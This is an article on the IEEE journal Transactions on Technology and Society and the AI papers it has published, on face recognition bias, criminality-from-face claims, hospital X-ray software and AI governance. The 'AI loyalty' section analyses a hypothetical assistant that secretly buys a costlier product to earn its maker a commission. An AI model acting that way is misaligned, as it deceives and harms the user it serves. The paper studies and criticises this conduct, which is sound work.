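# IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society: its founding, aims and papers on AI

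## How the journal was founded and what it set out to publish

*IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (TTS) is a quarterly, online-only research journal on how technology and society affect each other. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been one of its main subjects since the first issue, in March 2020. Its publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is a professional body with more than 486,000 members that publishes journals, runs conferences and sets technical standards. Its member societies do much of this work, and one of them, the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), runs TTS. IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society and its Computer Society co-sponsor the journal.

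SSIT marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2022. Katina Michael, Roba Abbas and George Roussos recount in *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (2023) that SSIT's founders were engineers who were criticized for trying to bring ethics into their profession. Their editorial is the fullest account of the journal's founding. Michael and Abbas were then the journal's co-editors-in-chief and Roussos was a senior editor, so all three had a stake in its success.

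The society has published *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* since January 1982. IEEE uses "Transactions" for peer-reviewed research journals rather than magazines, but SSIT's magazine is also peer-reviewed. IEEE SSIT's call for papers of October 2019, *SSIT Launches* (2019), describes TTS as the society's "second refereed publication", the magazine being the first. The editors distinguish the two by their treatment of theory.

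### From proposal to first issue

John Impagliazzo, a professor emeritus at Hofstra University and SSIT's vice president of publications, had hoped for a research journal since 2014. Other members of the society's Board of Governors agreed that SSIT would fall short of its mission without one. They also had to consider that a new journal would strain the small society's money and staff.

In 2016 SSIT asked Michael, then the magazine's editor, to lead the writing of a full proposal for the periodicals committee of IEEE's Technical Activities Board. The process had five steps, and a market survey followed in 2018. IEEE requires this survey for every new periodical so that a society supports its case with data. SSIT commissioned IEEE's Strategic Research group to survey IEEE's readers.

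The October 2019 call invited papers of two, six or ten pages. Each had to contain a research aim or question, a comprehensive literature review, a methodological approach, results, findings and a conclusion. SSIT said it would look favourably on teams drawn from engineering, business, the humanities, the social sciences and law. The first issue appeared in March 2020. (The abstract of the 2023 editorial gives January as the launch date, but its text, like the call, gives March.) Under a special agreement, SSIT made all of the journal's 2020 content free to the public during that year.

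### What the editors ask of a paper

Most IEEE Transactions cover one technical field. SSIT's subject cuts across nearly all of them, and IEEE SSIT's *Scope* gives this as a reason for having the journal. The journal's topics include energy, health, education, regulation, the future of work and the philosophy of technology. Michael, Abbas and Roussos add that papers may examine effects on individuals, organisations or society as a whole. The intended reader knows technology but need not specialise in the paper's subject.

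Many of the papers deal with socio-technical systems, which are technologies considered together with the people, organisations and rules that shape their use. *Responsible AI* (Peters, Vold and colleagues, 2020), published in the first issue, analyses one example, online therapy. The software lets patients and therapists exchange written messages, but whether the service helps anyone also depends on the therapists whose work it changes, the relatives or clinicians who may see a patient's data, and health privacy law. It may also depend on employees who have to read and label private conversations to train an algorithm.

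The 2023 editorial sets out ten "foundational pillars" for such research, which the editors say have guided the journal from the start. The pillars overlap a good deal, so they are easier to group by what they require of an author.

One of the journal's pillars is theory, and every article must use a theory or theoretical framework, extend one, or apply one in a new way. Michael, Abbas and Roussos call this "fundamentally what distinguishes the Transactions from the Magazine". The magazine has covered technological controversies for four decades, and the board wanted a place for developed research that would contribute to theory as well as practice. A good description can be enough for an article about a controversy, but a theoretical contribution has to define its terms and give other researchers something to test or apply to another case. For new theory, the editors ask for the history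 of the terminology, testing, validation and "end-to-end proofs", a standard few papers on ethics could meet literally. In practice the threshold is much lower, because a new application of existing theory is enough for publication and the journal's scope also includes reviews, surveys and tutorials.

The editors are permissive about method and accept interviews, surveys, ethnographies, experiments, improved algorithms and Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers repeated rounds of questions. Research on people needs approval from an ethics board. Projects built around a real-world case must follow a rigorous process, and the editors encourage teams to let an independent third party oversee it.

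Three of the pillars (Scholarship and Advocacy, Insights, and Evidence) concern primary evidence. Authors may argue for a cause if they support it with such evidence, and the journal has published independent researchers who represented citizens in their own municipalities. Data should come from people who gave informed consent, and authors should anonymise it before they share it. The editors do not condone "web scraping or unauthorized surveillance of private communities", but they do not reject all online data. The same issue as the pillars includes a study that used social media posts as feedback on water quality.

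In another group of pillars, the editors ask authors to consider more than one party. Under Human Responsibility, they want engineers to follow the question "Can we do this?" with "Should we do this?" and then to ask how to get the best outcome for everyone. In two more pillars, they call for the views of different stakeholders and for work across disciplines. One example is a paper in the same December 2023 issue on whether an employer may require workers to wear exoskeletons, which support the body during heavy work. The devices may reduce injuries, but they may also fit some bodies badly, and an employer could use them as a reason to assign extra tasks.

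The editors also want papers to produce something usable, such as a design improvement, an impact assessment or a policy recommendation. They accept a shared data set as an outcome in its own right.

The pillars are better read as preferences than as a checklist, because much of their wording is qualified ("typically", "wherever relevant"). The wording is firmest on theory and ethics approval. The October 2019 call did not list theory among the required parts of a paper, although SSIT said at the time that it wanted "deeper theoretical, methodological, and applicatory contributions".

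### The first year's papers and editorials

The first issue had a study of face recognition accuracy across race and skin tone, a paper on the risks and opportunities of digital psychiatry, and one on the technological vulnerability of city dwellers. The paper by Peters and colleagues comes closest to the programme the editors later wrote down. By 2020 there were more than 70 public sets of ethical principles for AI, and engineers could not tell from them what to do. The principle of fairness, for instance, might justify extra support for one group of users or forbid it, depending on the context. Peters and colleagues argue that no principle can be both specific enough to settle such cases and broad enough to apply everywhere, but that a profession can supply a process, with a record of the values and reasons behind each decision.

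Peters and colleagues' Responsible Design Process adapts a diagram that the UK Design Council popularised, in which designers alternately widen and narrow their options. A team researches users' needs, draws insights from the data, generates ideas and builds prototypes. In each phase, the team also works to support users' psychological wellbeing and analyses the ethical effects. Peters and colleagues keep these two tasks separate because psychologists already have tested measures of wellbeing, while questions of fairness or democratic participation need other methods. They also add a phase after launch, since people use products in ways that no team foresees.

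The companion framework, the Spheres of Technology Experience, is a guide to where effects may appear. It has six levels:

- adoption, meaning the pressures that lead someone to take up a technology
- the interface
- the task that the technology supports
- the behaviour to which the task contributes
- the user's life as a whole
- society, including people who never use the product.

Separating these levels matters because one product can have opposite effects at different levels. A video game may give a player a strong sense of autonomy during play but reduce their autonomy overall if compulsive play crowds out work and family. A designer with only one level of analysis would give a misleading answer about whether the game supports autonomy.

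Peters and colleagues then applied the frameworks to text-based therapy for depression and anxiety, at the request of a health technology company. They organised their advice under five principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. The team advised that patients should control when the service shares their data and with whom, and that developers who label therapy transcripts may need training to cope with distressing material. The training data must also represent everyone the service is for, because an algorithm trained mostly on affluent university students will work best for people like them.

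The case study shows that the frameworks can generate detailed advice, but not that they lead to better products. Peters and colleagues did not compare teams that used the frameworks with teams that did not, or follow the therapy service after the company received the advice. They want patients, therapists and families to take part in ethical analysis, but their own analysis was a literature review by researchers, which the company later combined with its own user research. They present the analysis as one input to the research phase and state that no process can guarantee a harmless product.

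The editors took up similar concerns in their own contributions that year. Each issue opened with a joint editorial, according to the contents lists in IEEE SSIT's *2020 Issues*, and the second issue's was titled "Manufacturing Consent: The Modern Pandemic of Technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the habit of treating a social problem as one that a new device or program can solve. In the first months of COVID-19, for example, governments hoped that smartphone apps could automate contact tracing, the work of finding the people whom an infected person had met. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a later study of the Dutch app, opens with a question from Pieter van Boheemen: "If the app is the answer, then what is the actual question?" The apps put privacy at risk and were likely to raise many false alarms, and their overall effectiveness remains doubtful.

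The third issue's editorial was on ethics in the design of AI and autonomous systems, and the fourth's was "Humans in the Loop: Learning to Trust in AI but to What Extent?" A human in the loop is a person who checks an automated system's output or can overrule it. This safeguard depends on how well that person judges when to trust the system. Two papers in the fourth issue dealt with cases of this problem. One proposed trustworthiness ratings for chatbots, and the other argued against the idea that software can recognise a criminal from a photograph of a face.

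### Peer review and papers by editors

Authors submit through ScholarOne, an online system that records all correspondence between editors and reviewers. According to IEEE SSIT's *Transactions on T&S Editorial Board*, manuscripts first go through a desk review, and a co-editor notifies the authors if a manuscript is out of scope, poorly written or wrongly referenced. Papers that pass go to associate editors and reviewers, and the co-editors and editor-in-chief advise on acceptance, revision or rejection.

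Rules common to all IEEE journals also apply. IEEE gives editors-in-chief 90 days to tell authors whether an article is suitable for publication, according to its summary of their duties. Each article needs at least two independent reviewers, according to the IEEE Vehicular Technology Society's *information editors* page. *For Authors*, from the IEEE Engineering in Medicine and Biology Society, cites IEEE's operations manual for the same requirement.

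TTS had to handle papers by its own editors from the start. Michael co-wrote the first issue's paper on city dwellers, and Rafael Calvo, a co-author of *Responsible AI*, was one of the journal's co-editors. According to the IEEE Computer Society's guidelines, IEEE's manual requires an editor-in-chief's submission to pass "to another qualified person", such as an associate editor. For its own periodicals, the Computer Society also requires editors-in-chief to get approval before they submit and strongly advises them not to submit while in office, but these additions do not bind SSIT. *Responsible AI* arrived on 11 November 2019. An associate editor, M. Michael (not Katina Michael), recommended publication, and the journal accepted a revised version on 6 February 2020.

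### Changes of editor

Michael, of Arizona State University, served two three-year terms as editor-in-chief. When the second term began, submissions were rising and SSIT's publications were growing internationally, so the Board of Governors approved a shared editorship. SSIT named Abbas co-editor-in-chief of TTS from 9 May 2023. Abbas, of the University of Wollongong in Australia, studies the design of socio-technical systems and chaired SSIT's technical committee on the subject.

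Roussos and Jordan Richard Schoenherr applied together to succeed them. In January 2026, Roussos became editor-in-chief and Schoenherr became co-editor-in-chief, as announced in IEEE SSIT's *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025). Roussos is a professor of pervasive computing at Birkbeck College, London, and was on the founding editorial team. Schoenherr is a psychologist at Schreiner University who has advised Canadian government departments on ethics and written a book on ethical AI. Both were already senior editors of the journal, and Michael welcomed the "diverse interdisciplinary strengths" they would bring.

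They introduced themselves in a joint editorial, "Building on a Legacy of Interdisciplinary Excellence: A New Chapter for IEEE TTS". The contents listed in IEEE SSIT's *2026 Issues* support the emphasis on continuity. The journal still publishes editorials by its editors, special issues and work on subjects ranging from drone navigation to how people charge lithium-ion batteries. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is now much more prominent. Schoenherr wrote one editorial on its possible effects on collective memory and another on its implications for the realism of simulators, and D. Petkovic asked in a guest editorial whether it will be "Our Tool Or Our Future Master?"

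## Papers that test AI systems and the claims made for them

Some of the AI papers in TTS provide the primary evidence the editors demand by measuring what a system does. Others examine other people's evidence, such as a published experiment, a hospital's new software or a body of earlier studies.

### Face recognition errors by race and skin tone

News reports on face recognition generally missed the difference between recognizing a face and labeling it as male or female, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by research teams at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame. Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female, and one program mislabeled 0.8% of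 lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. By 2020 major news outlets had reported that face recognition makes more errors the darker a person's skin is, and some of this coverage followed the 2018 study.

Members of those teams had tested the claim about skin tone in the first issue of TTS. Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues (2020), in *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race*, measured two kinds of error separately:

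- The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepts as the same person.
- The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that the system rejects.

Both depend on a threshold. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the system accepts every pair that reaches the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false matches and more false non-matches. The invented scores below show what can happen when an operator uses the same threshold, here 58, for two groups of people.

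| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for pairs of different people | 20, 30, 40, 50, 55 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 65 |
| Scores for pairs of the same person | 56, 70, 75, 80, 90 | 66, 80, 85, 90, 100 |
| False match rate | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| False non-match rate | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Every score in group B is ten points higher than its counterpart in group A, so the software tells people apart equally well in both groups. But group B has all the false matches, and group A has the only false non-match. Group B would have the same errors at a threshold of 68 as group A has at 58.

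Researchers often compare face recognition accuracy between groups with a ROC curve, which plots the trade-off between false matches and false non-matches across all thresholds. Two groups can have identical curves but different error rates at the same threshold. For this reason, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2019) argued in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* that such comparisons are irrelevant to real systems with a fixed threshold.

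The 2020 experiments used MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs, and two neural networks, ArcFace and the older VGGFace2. At a fixed threshold, the African-American photographs had a higher false match rate and a lower false non-match rate than the Caucasian photographs. Skin tone, face shape or photograph quality might explain this difference.

To isolate the effect of skin tone, Krishnapriya and colleagues compared African-American men only with one another. They sampled pairs of different men whose scores were just above a level that only 1 in 10,000 such pairs reaches, where false matches occur, and other pairs from the middle of the range. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and at least two agreed on 93% to 96% of the images. If darker skin caused false matches, darker ratings should have been more common among the high-scoring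 pairs. But with both networks, the ratings were distributed almost identically in the two samples. Krishnapriya and colleagues concluded that they had "no clear evidence" that darker skin causes a higher false match rate.

That conclusion covers a limited range of people, because the experiment left out women and had too few photographs rated I or II to compare dark skin with light skin. Ratings made from photographs also depend on the lighting. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) presents evidence that skin tone should not be measured from photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

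The photographs in MORPH were taken under more controlled conditions, but those conditions still varied. In a follow-up, *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021), the team used the grey background of each photograph to correct its colours. An automated measure rated most of one person's 150 photographs as skin tones I to III before correction and III to V afterwards. Using corrected images and six raters, the team again found little difference in skin tone between the high-scoring pairs and the rest.

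When police search a database for an unknown face, every photograph in it is another chance for a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search through 100,000 photographs of other people will produce ten false matches on average, and a group with twice that rate will get twenty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition, models this relationship in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. In 2019 NIST ran searches on an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and found more false positives for African-American women, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). Some algorithms did not have this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

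*Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the wider literature. The most consistent finding was that systems recognised women less accurately than men. Several studies also found differences by race, though no race was inherently harder to recognise. Algorithms from Asia did better on Asian faces and those from Europe on Caucasian faces, presumably because of the photographs used to train them. In NIST's 2019 tests, false negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

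Drozdowski and colleagues also criticised the research they surveyed. Many studies reported only general accuracy, which can conceal opposite errors like those in the table above. Most used small data sets and had trouble separating the effect of race or sex from that of pose and lighting. NIST had large, realistic data sets, but outsiders may not be able to reproduce its results because they cannot get the data or the commercial software. Krishnapriya and colleagues had used networks and photographs that other researchers could obtain.

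The error rates from 2019 and 2020 are for older software and are a poor guide to current products. Haiyu Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the causes of errors in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*. They sorted the MORPH photographs by the brightness of the face, which depends on exposure as well as skin tone. When both photographs in a pair are too dark or too bright, they contain less detail, and the software is more likely to match two strangers. For Caucasian men, ArcFace's false match rate was 166% higher for strongly overexposed pairs than for pairs of medium brightness. For African-American men, it was 24% higher for strongly underexposed pairs.

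Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person. This would probably reduce the racial gap in false matches but not close it, because ArcFace falsely matched African-American men about four times as often as Caucasian men even at medium brightness. A commercial program tested on the same photographs had the opposite bias, falsely matching African-American men about a third as often as Caucasian men. Anyone who claims that face recognition is less accurate for one race therefore needs to specify the software, the threshold and the type of error.

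In a 2022 report that Wu and colleagues quote, NIST attributed false negatives (false non-matches) largely to poor photographs and noted that dark skin is harder to expose well. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* reports experiments in which training on equal numbers of each race did not guarantee an unbiased system.

### Claims to detect criminals from their faces

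*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) criticises studies that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces. It argues that these studies had basic design flaws and that the task itself is impossible. Kevin Bowyer, Michael King and Kushal Vangara, who also co-wrote the first-issue paper, wrote it with Walter Scheirer.

Their main example is a 2020 paper by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall, who reported 97% accuracy with a neural network. All 5,000 of its "criminal" faces came from a NIST mugshot collection, and all 5,000 "non-criminal" faces came from five other collections. The mugshots were greyscale prints that NIST had digitised with one model of camera and saved in a lossless format. The other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras, originally in colour, and saved in a compressed format. A network could therefore score well by recognising the source of a photograph,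 without learning anything about the face. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged the different conditions but thought these had contributed only slightly to the result. One of them later told Bowyer and colleagues of an agreement with the journal to retract the paper.

Bowyer and colleagues then built a classifier to show how easily this can happen. They labelled 1,721 of the NIST mugshots "criminal" and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public research collection, "non-criminal". A standard program recorded the directions of edges in small patches of each image. A simple classifier trained on 60% of the images correctly labelled 95.86% of the rest. It also labelled as criminal 63% of 689 photographs from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects probably included few or no convicted criminals.

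This experiment shows that Hashemi and Hall's accuracy figure is no evidence of a link between faces and crime. It does not prove that their network relied only on the source of the photographs, because that network was a different and more complex program. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study of this kind in which the photographs for each label come entirely from a different source. They suggest better tests, such as photographs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

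Their argument that the task is impossible rests on the labels. Suppose a developer has five photographs of one man: before he thinks of crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, during his prison sentence and after his release. The developer has to decide which to label "criminal". A developer who labels all five that way assumes that some people are born criminals and that their faces reveal it. One who changes the label partway through assumes that an intention, an act or a conviction alters the face. The law also varies by place and time. Marijuana use, for example, may be legal under US state law and illegal under federal law. Even a mugshot shows only that a person was arrested, and that person may be innocent.

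These examples are a strong case against software meant to detect a criminal nature, but they do not rule out a weak statistical relationship between appearance and conviction. Such a relationship could arise if juries distrust certain faces, or if poverty affects both how people look and how courts treat them. Bowyer and colleagues cite one study in which people did slightly better than chance at guessing who had been convicted, using photographs from a single source. Its author concluded that cues other than the face probably influenced the guesses and warned against using the results in criminal justice.

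An earlier paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang had provoked a similar dispute. They trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them criminals, and their best classifier was 89.51% accurate. They answered their first critics in Wu and Zhang (2016), *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They said they had wanted to test whether a machine could learn people's first impressions of strangers, and that they opposed any practical use of the method. They also called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth.

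Part of their reply concerns base rates. Wu and Zhang assumed that 0.36% of Chinese men are criminals and that the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Of 10,000 men, 36 would be criminals, and the classifier would flag about 32 of them and about 697 of the 9,964 others. A flagged man would therefore have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. The calculation is correct and is a good reason not to use such software, but it assumes the classifier's accuracy, which was the point in dispute.

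Critics had also suspected that the classifiers had memorised a small data set. Wu and Zhang replied that when they assigned the labels at random, the classifiers did no better than chance. This is some evidence against memorisation, but it does not rule out an effect of the photographs' sources, because random labels break the link between label and source as well as between label and face.

The photographs did come from different sources. The criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. Wu and Zhang had cropped out clothing and tried to limit the effect of differences between cameras. However, they could not control for social class, and they expected accuracy to fall if they did.

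### An inspection of X-ray software in a hospital

A classifier with sound training labels can also be of uncertain use to the people it is for. Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19*, examined the BS-Net software at the public hospital in Brescia, an Italian city that the first wave of the pandemic overwhelmed. BS-Net estimates how badly COVID-19 has damaged a patient's lungs. It divides a chest X-ray into six zones and scores each from 0 (no abnormality) to 3 (severe), using the Brixia score, a scale that two doctors introduced in March 2020.

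Engineers and radiologists developed BS-Net using 4,703 X-rays taken at the hospital in one month. From December 2020, radiologists there could open a panel showing its scores, a measure of confidence in them and a map of the areas that most influenced the result. The software had processed more than 19,000 images by mid-April 2021, but the emergency had eased by then and radiologists used the panel for only a fraction of them.

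The team followed a procedure called Z-Inspection, which applies the European Commission's expert guidelines for trustworthy AI to a particular system. The guidelines consist of four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven more practical requirements, such as privacy, transparency and accountability. The inspection had five main steps:

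1. The organisers assembled more than 50 experts, including radiologists, other doctors, computer scientists, ethicists and lawyers.
2. The experts met the people responsible for BS-Net and described how the hospital used it, who was affected and how others might use it later.
3. Eight working groups looked for problems separately, so that they would not influence one another, and then commented on each other's reports.
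4. Each group matched its problems to the European principles and requirements, and seven members merged the results into one list.
5. The team made recommendations to the system's developers and users.

The groups found more than 50 problems. They often agreed on a problem but assigned it to different requirements, depending on their professional background. Allahabadi and colleagues accept that this step is partly subjective. The framework gave people from different fields a common vocabulary, but most of the useful findings came from their knowledge of medicine and software.

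Allahabadi and colleagues selected five problems as the most important. One was that no clinical trial had shown that BS-Net benefits patients. The team recommended a trial comparing the software alone, a radiologist alone and the two together, to find out whether the software improves scoring. The doctors in the team also wanted to know whether better scores lead to better care, because the amount of visible lung damage often does not change a patient's treatment. They worried that a low score could cause harm. A collapsed lung needs urgent treatment but does not raise the Brixia score, so a busy doctor might wrongly treat the patient as low priority.

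The software might also bias the radiologists. At first they could see its score only after saving their own, but they asked to see it earlier because that suited their workflow. Seeing the software's score first can pull a person's own estimate towards it, so the team recommended that radiologists check the software's output only after writing their report. This would protect their independence, but the software would save less time than it was supposed to.

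The training data came from one hospital, and over 90% of the images came from machines by three manufacturers. Most images had a score from only one radiologist, although radiologists can reasonably disagree about the same X-ray. The remaining concerns were privacy and transparency. Officials had relaxed patient data rules during the emergency, and the team could not establish whether that waiver had ended or whether patients knew an AI system was involved in their care.

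Allahabadi and colleagues argue that if software is meant for a hospital overloaded by the pandemic, it is fairer to compare it with an exhausted radiologist than with a rested expert. They caution that doctors should not use an unvalidated score to make life-altering decisions, such as limiting someone's care.

The inspection was a self-assessment. Its participants included people with a stake in BS-Net, but no patients whom the hospital had treated while using the software. The team also did not study whether the scores changed radiologists' decisions, so it could identify plausible risks but could not determine how often they led to harm.

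### Explanations and trust

BS-Net's maps are an example of explainable AI, which gives users information about how a system reached its result. Developers often assume that such explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) tested this assumption in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. In the April 2025 preprint, they narrowed 1,305 studies to 90 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. TTS published the paper in 2026.

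A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 4%. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, and "weak" fits better. The coefficient in the preprint is 0.196 in a table and 0.194 in the text, which is a trivial inconsistency. A more serious one is that Atf and Lewis describe 30 of the 90 studies as qualitative, although they had planned to exclude qualitative studies, which do not normally produce a correlation to pool.

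The results also varied a lot from study to study. An estimated 78.3% of that variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Explanations may matter a lot to some users and very little to others, so a developer cannot assume that the average applies to a particular product.

A correlation also cannot show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favorably, and a well-made product may have both clear explanations and accurate results. A pooled figure from studies of different designs cannot separate these possibilities, but an experiment can do so by giving explanations to a random half of its participants.

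Even proof that explanations increase trust would not show that the trust is deserved. If BS-Net's maps made radiologists more confident in a wrong score, care would get worse even though trust had risen. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would have to measure whether users accept a system's correct advice and reject its mistakes.

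## Papers that argue how AI should be governed

A procedure such as Z-Inspection can apply ethical principles to one AI system, but only if someone agrees to an inspection and acts on the results. Several papers in TTS examine how published principles, product design, certification, technical standards and law could get organisations to do both.

### What published principles reveal

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examines how public statements of AI principles differ between governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which here include universities and professional associations. Most other researchers who studied such statements looked for what the statements had in common.

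They found 224 candidates through web searches, citations and existing collections, and kept 112 documents from 25 countries, most of them rich. Each document had to be dated between January 2016 and July 2019, be available in English or a good translation, and discuss both AI and ethics at some length. They left out most academic papers, opinion articles, industry standards and laws, along with documents on narrower subjects such as self-driving cars.

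Two researchers read each document separately and scored it on 25 ethical topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. The scoring took account of length, so one clear sentence in a single-page code could earn a 2. The researchers then spent more than 40 hours meeting to settle their disagreements.

| | Public sector | NGOs | Private sector |
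|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Companies averaged a lower score mainly because they left out more topics, each of which counted as a zero. When Schiff and colleagues excluded the zeros, all three sectors averaged between 1.5 and 1.63. The companies' documents were also much shorter, which may account for some of the difference in coverage.

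The most prominent topics overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Governments wrote more than companies or NGOs about unemployment and economic growth, and NGOs wrote more than companies about accountability and misinformation. Companies tended to emphasise problems that may have a technical fix, such as biased algorithms. About three-quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small committee, while about three-quarters of public-sector documents drew on a wider group. More than half of public-sector documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with about a third of NGO documents and a fifth of company documents.

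None of this shows how the organisations behave. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) describes statements of principle as "relatively low cost and low commitment" compared with putting them into practice. A company could score 2 for fairness with one sentence and never test its software, while another could test thoroughly and publish nothing. Schiff and colleagues considered scoring whether each document proposed any monitoring or evaluation, which would have been closer to evidence of conduct, but they found too few such plans to use. They suspect that some companies' statements partly substitute for real concern, but accept that motives are hard to establish from documents. They recommend interviewing the people who wrote the documents and assessing the systems themselves.

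### Assistants that serve two parties

A company can follow most of the common principles and still sell a product that works against its users. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, examine this problem in assistants such as Siri and Alexa. These assistants appear to work for the user, but their makers may earn money from advertising, personal data or sales, which can lead them to put their own interests ahead of the user's when designing the product.

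Suppose a user asks an assistant to order a kettle, and two kettles are equally good. One costs $30, and the other costs $40 but earns the assistant's maker a $6 commission. If the assistant orders the more expensive one, the user loses $10 and the assistant's maker gains $6. The user sees only a recommendation and can't easily find out that a cheaper kettle was just as good.

Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosing the commission is enough, because companies would bury the notice in terms of use that nobody reads, or show so many notices that people dismissed them without thinking. They propose a duty of loyalty modelled on the one that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Designers should remove clear conflicts of interest, make any that remain obvious to the user, and disclose the software's goals. Preferably, they should also let the user adjust the balance between, say, price,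 speed and privacy.

This requires a different business model. Aguirre and colleagues want a maker's income to depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it recommends. A phone company could include the cost in the price of the phone, or users could pay a subscription. The maker in the example would then have no reason to prefer the $40 kettle. However, people with less money might have to settle for disloyal assistants, and a subscription gives the maker a financial incentive to make users depend on the product.

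Aguirre and colleagues do not expect the market alone to produce loyal AI assistants, because consumers have often chosen speed or a low price over privacy. They suggest that legislators require companies to disclose conflicts of interest, and that consumer protection agencies treat a secretly disloyal assistant as a deceptive trade practice.

The main difficulty is defining a user's "best interest" well enough for a court to apply it. A user's interests may conflict, such as saving money and eating well, and serving one user may harm somebody else. Aguirre and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general, and the assistant delays the visitor's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant would reflect its user's regard for other people, within some fixed ethical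 limits, but concede that this would not restrain a user who has none. A law could more easily start with plain disloyalty, such as making a worse purchase in return for a commission, and leave the disputed cases for later.

### The special issue on soft law

In December 2021 TTS devoted an issue to governing AI through soft law, meaning programmes that set substantive expectations which government does not directly enforce. Soft law includes ethical principles, codes of conduct, technical standards and certification, while legislation and regulation are hard law. Guidelines that a ministry publishes but does not enforce are also soft law, because the distinction depends on enforcement rather than authorship.

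The issue came out of a project at Arizona State University, paid for by the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market research. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) write in their introduction that participants met in Washington on 9 January 2020 and presented preliminary articles at an online workshop on 9 October. Some of the articles then went to peer review. SSIT divided the final selection between TTS and its magazine. The TTS half has an editorial and six papers, as listed in IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society's *Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021* (2021).

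The workshops were held to find ways to make soft law more trustworthy and effective, so the collection was not a neutral comparison of soft law with regulation. All three guest editors worked at Arizona State, and Michael was also the journal's editor-in-chief. Two contributors to the magazine half, Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley, worked at the Charles Koch Institute. They argued that hard law should control government use of facial recognition but soft law should deal with commercial uses.

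Many contributors look for a substitute for a regulator's penalties. Marchant wrote about professional societies, and Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese about procurement, where a buyer can make good practice a condition of a contract. In the magazine, Lucille Tournas and Diana Bowman proposed that insurers require the firms they cover to comply with standards. Soft law can also become hard law. Emile Loza de Siles gave the example of NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework, which became a basis for binding requirements at several US federal agencies, and proposed that NIST write similar standards on bias.

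### How certification could work and where it could fail

*AI Certification*, by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), makes the special issue's most detailed case for certification, a kind of soft law. A certificate states that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. The argument starts from an information asymmetry, in which the developer of an AI system knows much more about it than its customers do. Customers therefore struggle to choose a good supplier and later to check that it is keeping its promises.

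Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes" only after many observations. One rejected job applicant cannot tell whether hiring software is biased, but an organisation with thousands of results could. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a company tested its software before release, stay hidden from outsiders however many observations they make. A certifier can collect the thousands of results and can also ask to see the company's internal records.

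If the certificate is accurate and customers value it, careful developers benefit from having it. Others then have a reason to improve, so the programme can work without a legal requirement. Cihon and colleagues support this step with research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Studies found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that firms with these practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations from another field, and firms that were already well run may have been more willing to seek a certificate.

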